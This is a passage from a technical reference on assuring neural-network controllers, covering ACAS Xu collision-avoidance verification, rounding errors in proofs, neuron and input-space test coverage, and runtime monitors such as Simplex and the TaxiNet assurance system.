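A proved property still has to control the hazard, and the one about the approaching intruder hardly does, although a network that violated it would clearly be defective. At the speeds it specifies, the gap shrinks by at least 1,940 feet per second, so aircraft 1,800 feet apart are within 500 feet of each other after at most 0.67 seconds. Even an immediate strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision therefore happens whatever the network advises. If they will not reach the same altitude for five seconds or more, they will have passed each other by then.

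Properties 1 to 10 are all open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single run of a network. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of runs, because each advisory changes the ownship's course and therefore the next input. Closed-loop verification includes this feedback by combining the networks with equations of motion for both aircraft. It then checks whether any permitted starting position leads to the hazard.

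Bak and Tran did this for the ACAS Xu networks under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. They round the positions to steps of 500 feet, the speeds to 100 feet per second and the headings to 1.5 degrees before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so they can simply run the network on each one.
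2. They divide all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 sets.
3. For each set, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keep only the positions from which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. They repeat this until no earlier positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case they have found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
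5. They replay the path on the original network without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, they make the rounding finer and try again.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and replaying these encounters without rounding also led to near mid-air collisions. In one, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, but the network commands a right turn back into it, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, according to a calculation from the published starting position.

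The usual measure of success can hide such cases. It compares the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system, so a system that causes a few new collisions can still score well if it prevents many others.

Bak and Tran also tried random simulation. In 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, they found about 17 near mid-air collisions on average, or one in 88,000. With changing altitude, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. Almost all involved a slow ownship and an intruder close to the speed of sound. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two speeds, but its averages are clear.) The backward search also found a near mid-air collision at quite ordinary speeds, about 120 km/h for the ownship and 430 km/h for the intruder. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no near mid-air collision had involved an intruder slower than about 1,020 km/h.

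Bak and Tran identify a likely cause for this last failure. When the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, the angle θ jumps from −π to π, although the actual direction barely changes. At that moment, a few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The networks' designers could probably fix this by representing the angle differently, so the counterexample leads back to a specific design decision.

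The method did prove the system with rounded inputs safe for one range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks allowed the aircraft to come within 498.5 feet of each other.

Even the proof for the fast ownship has two gaps. It applies to the system with the rounding step, not to the original networks. Bak and Tran suggest that a manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, while two aircraft approaching at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) presents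 a method that covers every instant. Its example has both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed starting speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, so it covers much less of the operating range.

### Rounding errors in the proof and in the aircraft

Katz and colleagues prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the network in an aircraft can give slightly different scores from the one in the proof. Their solver, Reluplex, also rounds, because it uses floating-point arithmetic. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Reluplex checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations from the original ones if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks and recalculations increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct answer.

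In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a proof false. They used networks that classify small images, and a solver meant to prove that no slight change to an image could alter its class. They darkened an image until the solver could only just prove this. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the class, and added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to it until the class did change, which the proof had ruled out. They also found that different ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips had different rounding errors, so a result for one need not hold for another.

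They did not test ACAS Xu, where rounding matters mainly when two advisories have almost equal scores. Picking the wrong one should rarely be enough to cause a collision. The unsafe encounters are a much bigger problem. Still, a proof is valuable because it has no exceptions, and rounding could introduce some that nobody would notice. A reported violation is easy to check by running the network on it, as Bak and Tran did, but if the solver wrongly reports that there is no violation, there is no input to run.

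Jia and Rinard recommend either including a safe upper limit on rounding errors in the proof or using networks that avoid floating-point numbers. They reject small adjustments to the solver's settings as a remedy. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem because it runs the actual network on every rounded input, but the manufacturer would have to run it with the same software and type of processor as in the aircraft.

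### Keeping the table where the network disagrees

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, instead require only that the networks give the same advice as the lookup table, because the authorities already accept the table. They argue that the ten properties have no explicit link to the collision avoidance standard and are not enough for certification.

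The method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. Within each box, the network may give only advisories that the table also gives for that box. In 87% of the boxes the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give the same one. Near the boundary between two advisories, it may give either.

DeepPoly, a fast tool, checks all the boxes first. It works with ranges, much like the hand calculation for the braking network, and returns either a proof or "unknown" for each box. Reluplex and another exact solver then check the unknown boxes. If they can't prove agreement for a box, the aircraft keeps the original table entries for it. During flight, a basic runtime monitor finds the current box and selects either the network or, as a fallback, the stored entries.

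The team also trained new networks on the entire table and measured their accuracy on the same data. This is harmless here because the table contains all the right answers and the proofs cover the points between its entries, whereas scoring the AI Clinician's retrained policy on its training records was a weakness. The networks that Katz and colleagues had checked have roughly 40,000 failed boxes, and the new ones have about 170. These counts are estimated from the sizes of the lists of failed boxes, 974 kB and about 4 kB, at 24 bytes per box.

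This design comes closest to restoring the chain of conventional software. An assessor can trace any input to a box, and the box to either a proof or a table entry. The table serves as the detailed low-level requirements that a network normally lacks. The link to the hazard now depends on the table, so any unsafe advice in the table is also in the network. Damour and colleagues therefore also compare the two designs in simulated encounters. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, develops the safety argument further for a future aviation standard.

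The result covers only a small part of the operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude and their speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues say that this is mostly the worst case and that slower aircraft would get similar advice. Bak and Tran's work gives reason to doubt this. With speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved in about a minute that the system with rounded inputs was safe, but they found collisions when the speeds could vary.

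Fixing the speeds leaves 304,000 boxes, and the exact solvers needed 48 to 63 hours for the difficult ones. The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many. At the same rate, the check would take about 660 to 870 years of computing time. Many computers could share the work, but at least part of it would need repeating whenever the network changed.

### Why a camera is harder

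Every proof about ACAS Xu starts from an input region that an engineer can write down. For example, "the intruder is straight ahead" becomes −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06. There is no formula over pixels for "a pedestrian is present", which is also why nobody can write low-level requirements for a pedestrian detector. Clavière and colleagues point out that a network's expected behaviour is usually specified by examples, which give the right answer only at single points.

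Engineers can define a region around a single example, such as all the images made by changing each pixel of a pedestrian photograph by a small amount. They then use the solver to check whether the network detects the person in every one of those images, a property called local robustness. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness for five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. For three of them, no change up to the largest size tested altered the advisory. For the other two, the solver found a smaller change that did. A proof for the pedestrian photograph would cover slight noise in that image, but not a construction worker in unfamiliar clothes or the same person one step further to the left, which would change many pixels by a large amount.

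The number of inputs is another obstacle, since a 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 input values, compared with five for the ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran state that their approach works only with a small number of inputs, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. *Conv-Reluplex (2026)* builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the method's potential. Better solvers may handle larger networks, but the property to be proved would still need a definition of a pedestrian.

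More recent work combines proofs with tests. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) write in *ScenicProver* that full verification of physical systems with learned components has long been intractable. Their tool divides a system into parts, proves what it can about some of them and tests the rest in simulation. One example is an emergency brake with three sensors that measure the distance to the car in front. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if that car is wide enough and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee.

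The system uses the median of the three distances. If the true distance is 30 metres, and the radar reports 29.5 and the laser 30.4, the median lies between those two readings even if the camera reports 80. When two sensors are accurate, the third can't move the median outside their range. Vin and colleagues can therefore prove that the distance is accurate whenever both guarantees apply, and use their simulations for the remaining conditions. For the same amount of computing, this gave a stronger probabilistic guarantee than testing the whole system at once. But the proof covers only conditions where the system would be accurate whatever the camera reported. In snow, or behind a narrow vehicle, the camera's reading can decide the result, so the evidence there comes from simulated tests.

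## Measuring test coverage by neurons and by inputs

Solvers can't yet prove that a camera network detects pedestrians, so engineers must test it on samples and decide when they have tested enough. In conventional software, structural coverage helps them decide. For learned controllers, researchers have proposed neuron coverage and input-space coverage instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. Input-space coverage measures how much of the range of possible operating inputs the tests represent.

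### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage in 2017. Each internal unit, or neuron, outputs a number, and the neuron counts as active if that number is above a chosen threshold t. For a set of tests,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above t in at least one test) / (total number of neurons).

Suppose a network has four neurons, and three tests produce these outputs:

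| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the tests activate the first three neurons, so coverage is 3/4, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.5 they activate only neurons 1 and 3, and coverage falls to 50%. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts only neurons that are active in every test, which would give 0% here, but the paper uses the measure in the sense above.)

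The threshold matters far more on real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the neuron coverage that ordinary test images achieved on eight networks, after scaling the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. A target such as "80% neuron coverage" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies a threshold, and nobody has derived a threshold from a safety requirement.

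Later criteria measure neuron outputs in more detail. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range seen in training, and top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in at least one test.

Modified condition/decision coverage, the criterion for the most critical airborne software, also has an analogue for neural networks. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one version, sign-sign coverage, which applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. To cover a pair, the tests must include two inputs between which both neurons change sign while the other neurons in the first neuron's layer keep theirs. This shows that the first neuron can affect the second independently.

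The toy braking network from the start of this reference shows how easy these criteria can be to satisfy. Its two units receive 20 − d and v, where d is the distance and v is the closing speed. The car brakes if the score s is positive.

| Object | 20 − d | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, approaching at 5 m/s | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 m, approaching at 5 m/s | −30 | 5 | −5 |
| 10 m, receding at 5 m/s | 10 | −5 | −5 |

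The first test alone activates both units, so it achieves 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. Between the first and second tests, the score changes sign, and the first unit is the only unit that does. Between the first and third tests, the score changes sign again, this time with only the second unit. The three tests therefore also achieve full sign-sign coverage, but the car still doesn't brake for an object 18 metres away approaching at 5 metres per second.

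Coverage is easy to measure, but it is much harder to show that higher coverage means a better test. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six criteria, including the analogue of modified condition/decision coverage, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

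### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

*DeepXplore* found thousands of errors. Its method starts with an image for which several similar networks give the same output and changes it step by step until one of them gives a different one, while trying to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. To keep the images realistic, it may only change the brightness or cover parts with small rectangles. On average, it found an error within a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left when shown a photograph of a road, but steered right into the guard rail when the photograph was slightly darker.

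The search looked for both disagreement and coverage, so these errors don't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the success of such methods probably comes from searching for errors directly.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more systematically. They took two standard adversarial attacks, algorithms that make small changes to an image until a network gives a wrong answer. They added a term to each attack to reward more even activity across neurons, and varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for networks that read handwritten digits, recognise objects or steer a car. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the suites. They called a correlation strong if it was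 above 0.7.

| Desired property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Correlations in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| Its images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the classes | 3 | 21 |

According to the paper's abstract, higher coverage leads to fewer defects being found, less natural images and more biased predictions. The first claim is too strong. Averaged over the networks, the correlation between coverage and finding failures was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, which indicates no dependable relationship rather than a harmful one. The share of successful attacks did fall from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose from 0 to 100,000, but an algorithm usually does worse at its first goal when it has to satisfy a second.

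The claim about biased predictions is weaker still, because all eight averages for that property are slightly positive. It rests mainly on a separate experiment with 300 images, 30 of each handwritten digit. After Harel-Canada and colleagues altered the images to raise neuron coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of them as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so an algorithm can raise coverage by making images look like an 8. This is a good reason not to use neuron coverage as a target, even if measuring it does no harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not go as far as calling it useless.

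Other experiments tested whether coverage helps improve a network. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated tests that increased coverage and retrained networks on them. According to a follow-up study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and an ordinary adversarial attack was more effective than the coverage-guided method.

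Despite these results, *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) justifies neuron coverage by analogy with code, where tests that run more statements are more likely to find a fault. It proposes using neuron activity to judge whether the inputs have covered all possible cases. The analogy fails in the toy network, where one input activates every neuron but leaves nearly all the cases untested.

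*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined Neural Coverage, a newer criterion that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023. It needs no threshold because it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, coverage is the variance of its outputs, so two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a coverage of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers coverage to 62.5, even though the suite still includes the original tests.

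Yuan and colleagues avoided such decreases by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final value is 62.5. In the opposite order, the value stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the coverage of the same tests by up to 10.42%. The criterion also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

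Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults that tests find, because a suite of only edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little, and a thorough suite of ordinary cases may reveal none. They are right that coverage and the ability to find faults are different properties, so the low correlations in the 2020 experiments don't rule out every use of neuron coverage. But a safety case can cite a coverage figure only if somebody explains what it is evidence for. If it isn't evidence that the tests can find faults, they need to show how else it is linked to safety.

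### Why an active neuron has no link to a hazard

Suppose a report shows that the tests never activated neuron 812 of a pedestrian detector. An engineer can't find out what that neuron is for by reading it, as they could with an uncovered line of code. *DeepXplore* illustrates neuron coverage with neurons that detect a nose or the colour red, but notes in a footnote that a neuron doesn't always correspond to a particular task. After retraining, the neuron with the same number may respond to something else.

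If a later test activates the neuron, we learn only that its value exceeded a threshold. In the toy network, the second unit is active for every approaching object, whether or not the car brakes correctly. The hazard arises from the combined values of the two units, but neuron coverage records only whether each one was active at some point. An assessor who starts from the hazard "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" therefore has no reason to require a test that activates one neuron rather than another.

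Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, which measures how well tests cover the inputs rather than the neurons. It compresses each image into a short list of learned features and checks which combinations of these features the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with finding faults, which makes it more promising than neuron coverage. However, the features have no names, so an engineer who finds a gap can't tell directly whether the missing images show fog, children or something irrelevant to safety.

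### Covering pairs of operating conditions

Engineers can avoid this problem by naming the conditions they want to test. They divide the operational design domain into attributes such as weather, light, road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, and give each attribute a few values. Each combination of values defines a cell, for example "rain, dusk, wet asphalt, dark coat". If a cell is uncovered, engineers can go out and take pictures that match its description.

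The number of cells grows very quickly. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would require over a million pictures with only one picture in each. Combinatorial testing therefore has a smaller goal, such as including every pair of values at least once. The ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values in total, and a single test covers 45 of them.

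With the values of each attribute numbered 1 to 4, the following construction covers all 720 pairs:

1. For the first five attributes, use a known table of 16 tests, an orthogonal array, in which any two attributes take each of their 16 pairs of values exactly once.
2. In each of these tests, copy the value of attribute 1 to attribute 6, the value of attribute 2 to attribute 7, and so on. This covers nearly all the pairs. But attributes 1 and 6 always have the same value, as do the other four copied pairs.
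3. Add 12 tests in which the first five attributes all have one value and the last five all have a different one. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose these two values, and together they supply every missing pair.

The result is 28 tests, or about one in 37,000 of the possible combinations.

| The tests must include | Number to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 40 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 720 | 28 are enough |
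| Every triple of values | 7,680 | at least 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Real projects also have to remove impossible combinations, such as fog with the sun directly overhead in a clear sky, and add others to cover any possible pairs lost with them.

Using so few tests relies on most failures having simple causes. If a detector fails whenever the road is wet and the sun is low, one of the 28 tests includes both conditions. If it fails only when the pedestrian also wears a dark coat, the tests may well miss it, because 28 tests contain at most 3,360 of the 7,680 triples, or 44%. Covering triples or larger combinations reduces this risk but requires more tests. Even when a test includes the right combination, it reveals the failure only if the detector fails on the picture chosen for that test.

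### Situations and suspected weaknesses

Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include, and it applies the same idea to things that degrade an image. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues at York compiled one such set, a list of 252 camera situations. An assessor can use it to trace a missed pedestrian in readable steps to a scratched lens, then to a situation in the list and the images that show it.

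The number of tests needed for this list also depends on how situations from its five groups are combined. Testing the situations one at a time takes 252 tests. The largest group has 108 situations, so 108 tests could include every situation on the list if each test combines one from every group and the combinations are possible. The second-largest group has 72, so covering every pair of situations from different groups would take at least 72 × 108 = 7,776 tests. Covering every full combination would take about 81 million. "100% situation coverage" could describe any of these efforts, so a safety case has to specify the list and the size of the combinations.

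In defect-based testing, engineers begin with the ways in which a component is likely to fail and choose tests that would reveal those failures. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapt this method from conventional software in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the data, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
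2. Measure the existing test data, and collect more if they fall short of the target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If its performance drops, the new data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other kinds of defect.

They tried this on a network that finds railway tracks in images taken from trains and trams. The 1,000 test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But the labels were hand-picked, and those for weather included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. (The score measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, as SMIRK's verification did for boxes.) The 99.7% didn't reflect this weakness because coverage is measured only against the listed conditions.

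In a second experiment, a network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original test images and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. Here each new test has a recorded reason, a suspected difficulty with snow, and an engineer can connect that reason to the hazard of driving past a stop sign.

The third step has a weakness, however, because almost any network performs worse when images are damaged enough. Random noise reduced the railway network's score to below 5%. When Sahu and Carlan generated images to fill every gap in the pairs of neuron activations, the stop-sign network missed 98.33% of the signs. We can't draw conclusions about safety from either figure until somebody shows that similar images can occur in operation. Sahu and Carlan make this point about adversarial images, and it applies equally to noise and to images generated to activate neurons.

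As with any test set full of difficult cases, the average over these images is not the failure rate to expect in normal driving. It overestimates failures if too many of the images show snow, and it may underestimate them if the list omits a difficult condition.

### Weighting cells by frequency and harm

CUBICS, the method that weights each situation by how often it occurs, deals with the first of these errors. If wᵢ is the share of operation spent in situation i and pᵢ is the probability of failure there, the overall probability of failure is

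w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of images from car cameras. They recorded whether the detector found each person in 10,000 images and grouped the results by weather and time of day. They estimated recall as (found + 1)/(found + missed + 2), which pulls estimates from very small samples towards one half.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
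|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall recall of 0.653 is close to the recall on clear days and doesn't reflect the much lower recall in fog, where the detector found 5 of 22 people. With so few people, the true recall in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, even if the 22 outcomes were independent. They may not be, because several people can appear in the same photograph.

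Weighting by frequency doesn't solve this problem, because a rare situation has almost no effect on the total. If the detector had missed all 22 people in the fog, overall recall would have fallen only from 0.6532 to 0.6530. Herd and colleagues therefore report a separate estimate and uncertainty for each situation. When they combine these into one figure, the recall is the same as in the pooled calculation, but the uncertainty is 21 times as large. An engineer can use the separate estimates to decide where to collect more images or whether to exclude fog from the operational design domain.

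The weights in this experiment reflect how often each situation appears in the dataset, which may not match where and when a particular car will drive. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated car. A failure rate measured by counting test cases is therefore always an approximation.

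Even perfect weights would leave out the severity of the harm. For example, a car might encounter 99% of pedestrians on lit streets, where it fails to detect 1% of them, and 1% on unlit country roads, where it fails to detect 20%. The country roads account for only 17% of all undetected pedestrians. If a detection failure there causes ten times as much harm on average, because the car is faster and the driver sees less, they account for 67% of the harm. A safety case can account for severity by multiplying each term in the sum by a severity factor, or by setting a minimum performance for each cell. The second option is simpler, and it also protects people in rare situations, which have little effect on an average.

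### When can a few samples represent a cell?

Every method that covers inputs assumes that behaviour within a cell is uniform enough for a few samples to represent it. Testing each pair of conditions with a single image requires a strong version of this assumption, that the controller gets either all the inputs in a cell right or all of them wrong. CUBICS requires only a weaker version, that failures in a situation occur at a roughly constant rate, which a team can estimate with enough random samples.

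Engineers can often justify the strong version for a hand-written rule, but it fails even for the toy network. One cell contains all objects closer than 20 metres that approach at up to 10 metres per second, and the car must brake for every one of them. If distances and speeds are spread evenly over the cell, the network fails to brake in 28% of cases, so a single random test would miss the fault with a probability of 72%. Ten random tests would reveal it with a probability of 96%, so the weak version would be enough here.

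The two driving photographs in *DeepXplore* are a more realistic example. They show the same bend in the road, and any reasonable list of conditions would put them in the same cell, yet the network steered left in one and right in the other. Even a complete list of inputs doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour within a cell. When Bak and Tran tested the aircraft collision avoidance networks on random encounters, near mid-air collisions were so rare that a few samples would almost certainly have included none.

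Unlisted features are a particular danger. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing at night, which would produce a cluster of failures inside a cell defined only by weather and time of day. Suppose that 1% of the pedestrians in a cell have some unlisted feature and the detector misses all of them. A hundred random samples would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such person. If the team chose its samples by script, or photographed people on a single street, it might never include one. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had plenty of images of the construction worker it often missed, but its safety case pooled them with images of other people.

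Harm also varies within cells. Herd and colleagues note that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view is worse than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden, although both count as one miss. Risk can therefore vary even when the miss rate is constant, and a cell for "rain at night" should probably be divided further by distance.

Simulated images may also differ from real conditions, since a cell labelled "fog" may contain only one programmer's version of fog. Sahu and Carlan tested their networks on artificial fog and snow. Real snow also covers signs, changes the light and makes the road white, so the stop-sign network could do better or worse in it. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether artificial data can replace collected data. The SMIRK team got different results from two simulators, which is another reason for caution.

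### Evidence for the uniformity of a cell

The simplest way to test part of this assumption is to collect random samples from many places within a cell and see whether the failures cluster. Suppose a detector misses 50 pedestrians in 1,000 independent images, 100 from each of ten streets. If the miss rate were the same everywhere, each street would have around five misses, and 15 or more on any of them would be very unlikely. If two streets have 25 misses each and the others have none, the cell contains at least one condition that is missing from the list. The team should look for it, add it as an attribute and test the new cells separately.

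An automated search can look for failures more efficiently than random sampling. A method like *DeepXplore*'s could vary brightness, position and clothing within a cell to try to make the detector fail. A long search that finds no failures supports the claim of uniformity, but only for the kinds of change the search can make. For networks with few inputs, a solver can replace the search with a proof, as the 2021 work on ACAS Xu did for boxes between the entries of its lookup table. Of the kinds of evidence discussed here, only such a proof establishes the strong version of the assumption.

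To check simulated images, a team could photograph the same scenes in real fog and in clear weather, add artificial fog to the clear pictures, and compare the detector's errors image by image. Average scores would not be enough, because they could be similar even if the detector missed different people in the two sets. The team would also need to repeat the comparison after retraining, because the new network may respond differently to the artificial fog.

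Burton recommends combining such evidence, because a measured failure rate is easier to trust if engineers also understand what causes the errors and how they are distributed. None of this evidence can cover a condition missing from both the list and the samples. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate has the same gap, and that it weights old and new observations equally even if performance has changed. Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested however much data a team collects, and recommend a runtime monitor to restrict the component's output when such an input arrives.

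## Runtime monitors around a learned controller

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks inputs, outputs or the state of the system during operation, so it can also respond to situations that nobody tested. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, attribute to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. It has four parts:

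- a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network
- a monitor that detects when the system is approaching an unsafe state
- a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify
- a switch that gives control to the fallback when the monitor raises an alarm

The controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system pulled it out of the dive. Such a system needs data on the aircraft's path and the ground's position, but not on why the pilot has stopped responding. Similarly, the main controller in a Simplex design doesn't have to meet traditional safety standards.

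### Tracing the hazard around the network

Because a network's code can't be traced to requirements, engineers can't rule out unintended behaviour in the network. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a set of slides from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) proposes containing such behaviour instead. In a Simplex design, the monitor and the fallback must prevent the network's unintended behaviour from affecting safety. Engineers can then trace the hazard to a requirement for these two components, and that requirement to conventional code and tests.

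Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the hazard is that it doesn't brake for a stationary obstacle. The fallback applies the brakes, which take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop, so the fallback must take over by the time the obstacle is about 43 metres away. For any speed v, the monitor's rule is:

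IF distance ≤ 0.5v + v²/12, THEN the fallback brakes.

An engineer can test this rule just above and just below its limit:

| Speed | Distance | Limit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 44 m | 43.3 m | network keeps control |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 43.3 m | fallback brakes |
| 10 m/s | 14 m | 13.3 m | network keeps control |
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 13.3 m | fallback brakes |

A noticeably wrong value for the delay or the deceleration would change at least one of these results. The requirement doesn't mention the network, so the four tests remain valid when the team retrains it.

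The 43-metre limit includes no margin. If the monitor receives a new distance only twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the monitor reacts, and the limit rises to 53 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres even with continuous measurements. A cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s covers 19 metres while the car stops, so on a dry road the fallback would have to start at 62 metres. The team has to add each of these cases to the formula or exclude it from the operational design domain.

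### An aircraft that follows a painted line

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network for steering aircraft on the ground. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Boeing designed it to take a camera image of the taxiway and return the aircraft's cross-track error (its sideways distance from the centreline, in metres) and heading error (its angle to the centreline, in degrees). A conventional controller uses both to steer.

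The main hazard is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists possible causes, including centreline markings that the camera can't see and a malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) turns the hazard into a testable requirement that the aircraft stay within 2 metres of the centreline throughout the taxi run. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which Boeing's system violated its specification. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway.

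Collins Aerospace and three partners built a runtime assurance system around Boeing's taxiing platform. The work belonged to Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer describes four monitors:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity from GPS to estimate the cross-track error | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position |
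| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the other two position estimates is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To let the aircraft resume after an intervention |

The position monitors must be used together because small errors accumulate. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 5 centimetres per second sideways, the estimated position is wrong by 2 metres after 40 seconds, the maximum permitted offset. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the inertial estimate reaches the same error after 20 seconds. The inertial monitor can therefore bridge a short gap but could hardly monitor a long taxi run.

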